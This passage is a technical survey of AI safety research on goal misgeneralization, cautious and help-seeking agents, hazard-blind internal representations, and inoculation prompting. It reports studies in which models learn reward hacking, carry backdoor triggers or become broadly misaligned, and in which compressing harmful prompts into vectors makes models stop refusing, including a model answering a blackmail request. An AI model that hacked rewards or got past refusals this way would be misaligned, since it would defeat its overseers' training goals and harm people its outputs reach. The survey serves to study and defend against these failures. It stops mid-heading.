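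Still, the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. It had also practiced in the new levels, while the standard agent had not, so practice may explain part of the difference. ACE is proprietary, so others cannot easily examine how it separated the coin from the wall. Designers who can collect rewards in varied levels have a simpler remedy. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on ACE for data in which the misleading correlation always holds.

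### Caution when candidates disagree

Averaging could work in CoinRun because an agent can satisfy both goals by running to the right-hand end and then going back for the coin. When goals conflict, averaging can hide that an action is seriously bad under one of them. If one candidate goal scores crossing a patch of ground at +3 and another scores it at −1, the average is +1 and the agent crosses. An agent that judges each action by its lowest score stays off, provided that staying off scores 0 under both goals.

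Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this kind of caution for rewards that people write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. A candidate reward with weights $w$ then has the probability

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward and $\tilde\phi$ counts the features of the behavior that reward produces in training, such as the number of steps on grass. The constant $\beta$ expresses how competent we assume the designer is, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that give a high reward to everything.

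In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and forgets that lava exists. Because the training maps contain no lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behavior there, so the written reward provides no evidence about it. The robot samples a set of candidate rewards and chooses the path $\xi$ that does best when each step is scored by its least favorable candidate:

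$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s\in\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Some candidate rewards penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. In the experiments, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier had to assign lava to one of those categories and sometimes labeled it a target.

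This caution applies to anything new, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The worst case also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the starting position is worth zero under every candidate goal, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. The researchers expected that robots would eventually need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

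*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious agent that sometimes hands a decision to a mentor. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold. A higher threshold includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help does not need a list of candidate goals, but it does need to recognize when to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, which supplied the next action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tried two ways of detecting unfamiliar situations:

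- **Uncertain actions.** The agent asks when, for example, it gives a low probability to its most likely action.
- **Unusual observations.** A method called Deep SVDD learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags those that land far away. The researchers applied it to the game's images and to the agent's internal features.

The researchers set the thresholds from training data. An agent that asks its supervisor whenever its top probability is below the 20th percentile of its training values asks on about 20 percent of steps. The researchers used this percentage to measure the demand on the supervisor and did not subtract it from the reward, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

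Across 1,000 levels, agents using any of the methods collected more coins than the unaided agent, even when they rarely asked for help. But agents that asked when they were uncertain which action to take mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than any of the uncertainty measures and about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD, probably because the mentor stepped in earlier. Late help can still rescue a level in CoinRun, but it would be useless after an irreversible mistake.

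To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers used the test levels themselves to train strategies for asking the mentor for help. A strategy given the game's images asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, so a detector that relied on them could not pick up that it had moved. Agents using either strategy got more coins than the mentor did alone, which shows how much performance the practical methods failed to recover.

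Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the tests to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They charged for help by reducing the reward on each step that the expert controlled:

$$r_t=R_t-\alpha\bar R$$

$\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\alpha=1$, an agent that always delegates earns about zero. The agents did not interact with the expert during training, so the researchers tuned them on a simulation in which a deliberately weakened agent delegated to the fully trained one.

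None of the 23 methods was best in more than 3 environments, and asking the expert at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The agent's uncertainty about its actions was a better signal for when to ask than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. In 10 of the 19 environments, strategies trained with access to the test environment and the expert did substantially better than the best practical method.

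Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when asking for help can guarantee safety. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. They first show that, in the worst case, any agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

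Their second result is more hopeful: over time, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that approaches zero. This requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and that an action the mentor recommends in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones. The second condition can fail with features like the CoinRun agent's, which make a level with a misplaced coin look like any other.

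### When the intended goal is not a candidate

Choosing between candidates cannot help if none of them is right. Suppose the training set contains large red circles and small blue squares, and the intended feature is shape. Two heads could learn color and size, which are as independent of each other as color and shape. A single label on an example where the heads disagree would then select one of the wrong heads. Further labels would reveal the problem, because each head would be right only about half the time. Designers therefore need more labels to check the head they chose.

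Adding heads does not reliably solve this problem, even if the heads are diverse. In a simple two-dimensional task, Lee, Yao and Finn found that 20 heads spanned the possible linear rules, but Benoit and colleagues proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For 1,000 unlabeled cases with two possible labels, there can be 1,999 heads, any two of which agree on at most half the cases, and none of which beats guessing. In practice, something else, such as the network's architecture or its earlier training, has to favor the right kind of feature. Replacing the best choice of these with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and using up to five heads did not close the gap. Better selection would not have helped either, because these tests assumed that designers always picked the best head.

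The person choosing between the goals can also be mistaken. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two candidate goals, telling the truth and predicting what the evaluator would accept. These differ only where the evaluator is wrong, and in those cases the evaluator's label would select the wrong goal.

### Tests on reward models and language models

The most extensive test on reward models is HyRe, from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. It adds 100 heads to a reward model and trains them all on the same human preferences. Each head also includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads different without a disagreement penalty. Designers then label a few comparisons from the new task and weight each head by its number of mistakes, $L_k$:

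$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

A head with one mistake therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with three. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning:

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
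| HyRe, 1 label per dataset | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 10 labels per dataset | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The heads contained more useful variation than a few labels could identify. The average gains were small, but gains were larger on some safety tests. With ten labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring a refusal when a model should not answer a question rose from 58.6 to 71.3 percent.

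In a separate test on harmlessness, reweighting raised accuracy only from 50.9 to 57.7 percent, while training directly on harmlessness data gave 73.3 percent. HyRe also did no better than equal weights on four datasets where the inputs themselves had changed, such as satellite and wildlife images. The researchers suspect that the heads could not express the right rule. They also warn that malicious users could supply examples that favor harmful heads.

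HyRe slightly improved the results when a model used the reweighted scores to pick the best of several summaries. The win rate against a random choice rose from 61.4 percent with equal weights to 63.5 percent with 16 labels. Picking among finished summaries applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, which could push a policy toward errors that the favored heads share.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) represents the alternatives with a single head that produces a distribution of rewards instead of one score. Designers can judge an answer by the low end of its distribution. When the researchers compared these distributions with repeated human ratings, answers that people disagreed about more tended to have more separate peaks. This method preserves disagreement among annotators but doesn't reveal a danger that they all overlook.

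Language models can also ask users what they want, but they may need training to do so. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models given planning problems with some of a person's goals hidden tended not to ask about those goals unprompted. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask. The researchers remove details from a full description of an image and reward the assistant for recovering them by questioning simulated users, who may run out of patience. They can calculate this reward only because they know what they removed, so they could not score an assistant on recovering a safety requirement that nobody thought to write down.

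## Internal representations that keep safe and dangerous situations apart

A system can respond to a danger only if its internal state differs when the danger is present. That state can fail to represent the danger, just as the CoinRun agent's features apparently failed to represent the coin.

An *encoder* is the part of a system that maps a situation $x$ to an internal state $z=E(x)$, and the rest of the system acts on $z$ alone. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *state aliasing* for cases where different situations get the same internal state. Aliasing is harmless if some action is safe in all the situations that share a state. But suppose a self-driving car must brake when a child is in the road, and must not brake when the road is clear and a truck is close behind. If both situations produce the same internal state, the car treats them alike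 and gets one of them wrong.

Acting at random does not solve the problem. Since no action is safe in both situations, any policy that acts on $z$ satisfies

$$P(\text{safe in }x_1)+P(\text{safe in }x_2)\le 1$$

One of these probabilities is therefore at most a half, so the chance of failure in the worse situation is at least 50 percent. Training the policy further cannot change this, because the limit comes from the encoder.

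Checking every pair of situations for a shared safe action is not enough to rule out a conflict. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give an example with three requests to a language model:

| Request | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assist, ask for clarification |
| 2 | Ask for clarification, refuse |
| 3 | Assist, refuse |

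Any two of the three requests share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable for all three. Each response fails on exactly one request, so the three chances of failure add up to 1 and the largest is at least a third. Choosing among the responses with equal probability keeps the largest at exactly a third.

Li and Shen prove that with $m$ possible responses, a conflict always involves some group of at most $m$ situations. Checking pairs and triples is enough when there are three responses, but ten responses may require checking groups of up to ten. Their example is constructed, and a candidate they found among natural-language requests did not hold up when they repeated the test, so we don't know how often such conflicts occur.

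### Why rare hazards are cheap to discard

The *information bottleneck* is a standard account of what an encoder should keep and what it should discard. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) calls a representation $Z$ of an input $X$ *sufficient* for a target $Y$ if $I(X;Y\mid Z)=0$, meaning that the input contains no further information about the target once the representation is known. The full input is always sufficient, so the bottleneck also penalizes the amount of information the representation keeps about it, as in InfoRM.

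Even if the target is the hazard itself, the encoder gains little by keeping it. A yes-or-no hazard with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 situations, this is about 0.011 bits. A detail that is equally likely to go either way, such as whether a door is on the left or the right, carries 1 bit, almost 90 times as much. The severity of the hazard does not appear in the formula.

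A hazard's severity affects how valuable it is to detect, but not how many bits of information its presence or absence carries. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and a precaution that prevents its damage carries a loss of 1. If the damage is 2, a system that cannot detect the hazard does best to ignore it, for an average loss of 0.002, while a system that can detect it loses 0.001 on average. If the damage is 10,000, the first system does best to take the precaution every time, for a loss of 1, while the second still loses 0.001. The value of detecting the hazard rises from 0.001 to 0.999, while the information stays at 0.011 bits.

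*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) measures a representation's usefulness by how much it improves decisions. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) similarly keeps the distinctions that change which action is best. Both approaches require someone to specify how bad each outcome is, so they do not preserve a distinction that nobody thought to include.

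Average prediction error can also be low even when a model's state no longer distinguishes two situations. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that if two situations share a state, a prediction made from that state must be wrong in at least one of them by at least half the difference between their outcomes. For example, if a push moves a box 10 cm in one situation and not at all in the other, the prediction must be off by at least 5 cm in one of them. But if the box moves in only one case in 1,000, always predicting no movement gives an average error of just 0.01 cm.

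Discarding is only one reason why a system may fail to respond to a hazard. Three kinds of failure need different remedies:

- **Information never observed.** The input does not reveal the hazard. The system needs another source of information, or it has to be more cautious.
- **Information discarded.** The input reveals the hazard, but the encoder drops it. Designers can retrain the encoder or add a second one.
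- **Information retained but unused.** The internal state contains the hazard, but the part that chooses actions does not respond to it. Designers can retrain or adjust that part.

### When the sensors do not reveal the hazard

Robotics provides the clearest tests. A *world model* is a network that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions, usually in a compact internal state called a *latent*. A *latent safety filter* uses that state to check each proposed action and substitutes a safer one if it predicts harm.

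Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary color camera, and succeeded every time when it also had a thermal camera.

Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation reduces uncertainty about safety, in order to diagnose such gaps before deployment. The color images removed 22 percent of the uncertainty, and the thermal images removed 80 percent. Overall accuracy was less informative. A simple classifier using the color images was right 87 percent of the time, but only 63 percent when safe and unsafe cases were given equal weight.

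The researchers also trained a world model to predict thermal images from color images, so that the robot needed the thermal camera only during training. This robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the robot with the thermal camera. Its color images contained no more information about the temperature than before. The extra training apparently taught it that lifting the pan helps, but didn't teach it to recognize when lifting was necessary.

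In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The researchers used recorded spills to set a threshold that would let only about 12 percent of spills through, a method called *conformal calibration*. With a full bottle, the filter allowed a spill in 14 percent of trials, whether or not the robot had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the robot completed the harmless pouring motion in 60 percent of trials with the sensor and 18 percent without it. Without the sensor, the filter kept the spill rate the same only by being more cautious, which meant blocking more safe actions.

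### When the encoder discards it

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a planner that pushed a ball through a maze toward a goal. The hazard was a block somewhere in the maze, visible to the camera. The researchers grouped similar latents and actions into *cells* and measured the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

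A filter that makes one decision per cell must block every action in a cell to block an unsafe one there. The overlap is therefore the minimum share of safe actions that such a filter must block to stop every unsafe action in the data. Practical filters can make finer distinctions, so the researchers also trained a classifier on each latent and calibrated it to let through about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

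They compared three ways of using safety labels:

| Use of safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Add the labels to the world model's training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Train a separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

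The third column of figures covers only actions that were unsafe because of the block. The first filter met its 2 percent limit overall but missed a far larger share of these actions. The researchers then moved the block so that the same action changed from safe to unsafe. The first filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86 percent of pairs.

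With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes with wall collisions fell from 37 to 6 percent. Wall collisions were even rarer with the other filters, partly because those filters often stopped the ball. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder also had a different architecture, which may explain some of its advantage.

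Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, perhaps because the labels were only a small part of what it had to learn. *SAFER* (2026), which trains a world model for driving, gives safety events extra weight in the loss and lets that loss shape the latent representation. It also penalizes the system for predicting that braking would increase the risk. *SAFER* does not let this penalty change the latent representation, because the easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to make the alternative to braking look more dangerous.

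A world model may drop a visible block because doing so makes its own next latent easier to predict. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that a model trained to make this prediction can reach zero error even after merging two different physical outcomes. The paper's remedy is *inverse prediction*, in which the model must also work out from two successive latents which action occurred between them. This penalizes merging the outcomes of two different actions. But the world model in the maze study already used a form of inverse prediction and still lost the block, probably because the ball's movement usually reveals how it was pushed, even without information about the block.

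Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, apply pressure to the outcomes directly. Their condition for failure, *counterfactual collapse*, is

$$d_z\bigl(\Phi(h,\alpha),\Phi(h,\alpha')\bigr)\approx 0 \quad\text{but}\quad d_y\bigl(y(h,\alpha),y(h,\alpha')\bigr)\gg 0$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are two possible sequences of actions. The model predicts nearly the same future $\Phi$ for both, although their real outcomes $y$ are very different. *Contrastive training* corrects this by pulling together predicted futures with the same outcome and pushing apart those with different outcomes. It focuses on futures that look alike but end differently.

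Zhou and Zhang tested this in simulation. In a task with a hidden object, their method succeeded 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.1 percent for the best of five earlier designs. In a maze with nearly identical corridors, it succeeded 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent. Without the pairs that look alike but end differently, its success rates fell to 67.5 and 69.1 percent, so most of the gain depended on those pairs. The outcome labels came from the simulator's hidden state, and none of the earlier designs received them, so access to the labels may explain part of the improvement.

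### When a guarantee can survive a lossy encoder

An encoder that discards information can still support a safety guarantee if the missing part has a limited effect on safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this effect with a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For each latent $z$, they choose a reference situation $x_z$ and define the *fiber defect* as

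$$D(z)=\sup_{x:\,E(x)=z}\bigl(h(x_z)-h(x)\bigr)$$

The supremum covers every reachable situation with latent $z$. The defect $D(z)$ is the most that safety can fall below the reference value while the latent stays the same. Designers can therefore extend a guarantee for the reference situation to the others by subtracting $D(z)$ and a margin for the world model's prediction errors from the guaranteed safety value.

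The defect stays finite if the discarded part of the situation settles over time. But if that part grows without limit, has no effect on the latent and keeps reducing safety, no function of the latent can guarantee safety. A monitor that receives only the latent and the actions cannot detect the failure either.

For example, in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole on a track, the encoder kept the pole's angle and rotation but dropped the cart's position. Two runs had identical latent histories, but the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8. The error in predicting the latent was also identical, so it could not be used to detect the earlier exit in advance.

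The training remedy is a *safety-readout loss*, which requires a simple linear function of the latent to recover the cart's position. The researchers trained 30 encoders with this loss and 30 without it. They scored safety as 1 at the center of the track and 0 at either end. The median estimated defect was 0.803 without the readout and 0.032 with it. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout had some room left for a guarantee, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

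All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the improvement was in what designers could hope to guarantee, not in visible behavior. The estimates came from samples, so they do not on their own certify any encoder as safe. The remedy requires designers to know which quantity matters for safety and to have its true value during training.

### Language models that act on a few features

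The shared-state argument applies to any system that acts on an internal state, including a language model. The guarantees from control tasks are harder to apply to language models, because they rely on a computable measure of safety and on assumptions about how the system changes over time. A language model that can read its whole prompt also has less need to represent different situations with the same state than a robot that plans with a small latent state. The closest parallels are components that receive only part of the information, such as a controller that reads a few internal features.

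Li and Shen studied such a controller, which chose whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. They call its input *decision-sufficient* if the best possible controller with that input does as well on average as the best one with full information. If it is not, the loss of an actual controller divides into three parts:

$$R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{full}}=\Delta_{\text{information}}+\Delta_{\text{rules}}+\Delta_{\text{fitting}}$$

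$R$ is average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The first gap comes from information missing from the input, the second from restrictions on the controller's rules, and the third from imperfect training. With 16 features from Qwen2.5, a small open model, the gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022. Better rules and training could remove the second and third gaps, but removing the first would require a different input.

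In another test, the controller received the written policy and two on/off features from SmolLM2, another small model. Two people rated the responses to 96 requests. Missing information alone raised the lowest achievable loss by 0.117 with one set of features and 0.108 with another. For example, a request about arranging an accessible meeting and a request to fabricate supporting documents produced the same two feature values, so the controller had to treat them alike, although the best response was to assist with the first and refuse the second.

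The two on/off features divided the requests in the wrong places, although their four combinations were enough to indicate one of three responses. Many of the gaps disappeared when the controller received more features, though only on the requests tested. The study compared full information directly with the selected features and did not trace where the loss occurred, so the missing information may have been present elsewhere in the model.

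Systems that judge whether a language-model agent has acted safely face a similar problem, since the record of its actions can be very long. *DRAFT* (2026) divides a judge's error into *extraction error*, which comes from losing evidence when the record is condensed, and *readout error*, which comes from using the remaining evidence poorly. *TRACE* (2026) gives the judge both the full record and the condensed version, because the condensed version can omit crucial details.

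### Compressed prompts and refusals

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, November 2026) suggests that a language model can keep the meaning of a dangerous request and still fail to refuse it. Nguyen and Lin tested *context compression*, which replaces a long text with a smaller set of vectors to make a model cheaper to run. An encoder learns to produce vectors from which the text can be reconstructed. The encoder normally compresses a document and leaves the user's request as text, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the entire request, so the model had only the vectors to read.

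They used two compression methods, ICAE and ARC, and three sets of harmful prompts, including the public benchmarks HarmBench and AdvBench. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates before and after compression:

| Model and method | Researchers' own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
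| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in every case, but by widely varying amounts. The models could still follow the requests. In one published example, a model gave a detailed, on-topic answer to a compressed question about blackmail.

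Nguyen and Lin explain the change with earlier work showing that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations. They located this direction using ordinary prompts and measured how far the activations lay along it. Harmful prompts that the models refused had high values, but after ICAE compression the values fell to about the level of prompts that the models answered. Because the encoder was trained only to preserve the text, nothing in its training favored vectors that trigger a refusal. Later fine-tuning can also disturb such features, so some methods penalize changes to them.

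The fix that Nguyen and Lin tested, *Memory Steering*, supports this explanation. They compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added note that it violated the model's safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions gave them a direction to add to the compressed vectors. A small classifier estimated which vectors contained harmful intent and scaled the change accordingly.

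At the highest strength tested, Mistral's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20.4 to 81.2 percent, above its rate without compression. On HarmBench it returned to 57.5 percent. With the classifier, the models still refused almost no safe prompts. The compressed vectors must therefore have contained enough information to separate harmful requests from safe ones, so the problem was mainly that the models did not use it.

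It is also a distribution shift, since the models learned to refuse requests written as ordinary text and then received vectors, which their safety training had not covered. Training the encoder to preserve refusals as well as text would be a natural remedy, but the study did not test it. Memory Steering works only with methods that produce a fixed number of vectors, so it could not fix the ARC results. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. The study also did not measure refusals when the request remains as text, which is the more common arrangement.

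## Tying unwanted behavior to a training prompt

A model can also learn an unwanted trait from the same examples that teach it something useful. Suppose a company wants a model to answer in French, but nearly all its French examples are in capital letters. Fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write in capitals as well as in French. Removing the examples in capitals would leave too few to teach French well. The same problem arises with code that is well documented but contains a security hole.

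*Inoculation prompting* keeps such examples and changes the prompts that go with them. Two groups arrived at the idea independently and published it in October 2025: Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

1. Write an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You write every response in ALL CAPS."
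2. Add it to the prompt of every training example, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

If this works, the model answers in French but uses ordinary letters, because nobody is asking for capitals any more.

### Why requesting the trait weakens it

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions differ most from the examples. If using capitals is a single yes-or-no choice, and the model chooses them with probability $p$, each training step pushes it toward capitals in proportion to $1-p$. Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.01 and the push 0.99, while adding the instruction might raise $p$ to 0.95 and reduce the push to 0.05. The instruction does not mention French, so the push toward French is as strong as before.

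Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere. To test this, they first taught a small model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This suggests that a prompt has to bring out the trait, and that just changing the wording between training and use is not enough.

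Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of the effect. For any trait, wanted or unwanted, it predicts

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,\bigl(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}}\bigr)$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the strength of the trait under an ordinary prompt, before and after training. $T^{*}$ is the strength that the training data rewards, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is how strongly the inoculation prompt brings out the trait before training. The factor $k$ is the change in the trait under the ordinary prompt divided by the change under the inoculation prompt, so $k=1$ means that everything learned with that prompt also appears without it.

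Here is the French example with invented scores from 0 to 100:

| | Capitals | French |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Before training, inoculation prompt | 85 | 0 |
| Level in the training data | 95 | 100 |
| After training, if k = 0.9 | 14 | 90 |
| After training, if k = 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

Ordinary fine-tuning would have taken the two traits to 95 and 100. With inoculation and a $k$ of 0.9, the model keeps most of the French and little of the capitals. If the prompt had raised capitals only to 25, they would have ended at 68, so a prompt that only weakly elicits the unwanted trait gives little protection against it. A low $k$ mostly damages the wanted trait, because the model learns all its French with an instruction that is later removed.

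The formula also predicts trouble when the instruction also brings out the wanted trait. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became nearly as playful as it would have with ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 combinations of trait, training data and prompt, $k$ stayed close to 1 and fell slightly for the largest changes. These were mild stylistic traits, so the result is weak evidence about harmful ones.

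If the prompt brings out more of the trait than the training data contains, the formula gives a negative change. A member of the project came to see this as the main mechanism, rather than the original theory that the instruction makes bad behavior count as obedience. In a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, this researcher argued that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training would not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

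### The 2025 experiments

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data:

| Model | What the examples taught | What the prompt requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Python code written to pass one visible test | Code that passes only that test | More correct solutions, fewer hacks |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews, with high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Higher ratings for those reviews | Best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
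| Gemma 2B | Arithmetic, with constant agreement with the user | Treating the user's answer as correct | Most such prompts reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic replies to Reddit posts | A mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

In the main coding experiment, every training example was a hack. With two of the four prompts, the model still wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training, probably because it also learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse.

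Developers can screen prompts without training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behavior in the original model. This measurement predicted how well a prompt would work, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. It failed for Qwen 2 on the coding task, where some prompts worked well even though none elicited any hacking. Safety training can cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful advice, possibly because the models refused, and that asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

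Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. On the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* later rebuilt this task so that the model could not take shortcuts, and found that inoculation rarely led the model to genuinely correct the user, which requires finding the error and giving the correct answer.

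Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capitals, then tested it on ordinary conversation. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model answered in English and often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. The method also worked when no example had both traits. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60 percent of the time, but it reliably answered in French when the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish to only the Spanish training examples.

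They then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behavior makes a model misaligned more broadly. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The three narrow datasets covered insecure code, reward hacks, and odd tastes in art and music, which are harmless but still caused some misalignment. In all three cases, the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention any fault in the code gave no protection.

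Another experiment involved a *backdoor*, a trigger that switches on bad behavior. A training prompt stating that the assistant was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared made the trigger much less effective, even though the prompt did not identify the trigger. In 2026, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* confirmed the effect on emergent misalignment in three models of 6.9 billion parameters, where a strong prompt cut the rate from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

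### Reward hacking in production training

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Anthropic also tested the method in its production reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published the results in November 2025 as *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) summarize those results and try to reconcile them with their own, which were less favorable.

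In the Anthropic study, models that learned to hack rewards also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training, like the original training, therefore lacked cases where the intended objective and the proxy lead to different behavior.

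Inoculation meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. In tests without that instruction, this reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehavior beyond the hacking itself, by 75 to 90 percent. The reduction does not imply that the models hacked less. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that initial training on text had taught the models to associate hacking with being misaligned, and that permission to hack interrupts this association. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

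How the examples are produced seems to matter. In the successful version, the model saw the same instruction when it produced an attempt and when it learned from it. When the researchers instead added the permission to recorded attempts and fine-tuned on those, misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tests. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes a related difference between general prompts, which worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the specific ones that Wichers and colleagues needed, which require knowing in advance how a model will hack. A model's own attempts are likely under the prompt that produced them, but a general instruction may not make another model's particular hack likely.

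### Leakage and lost skills

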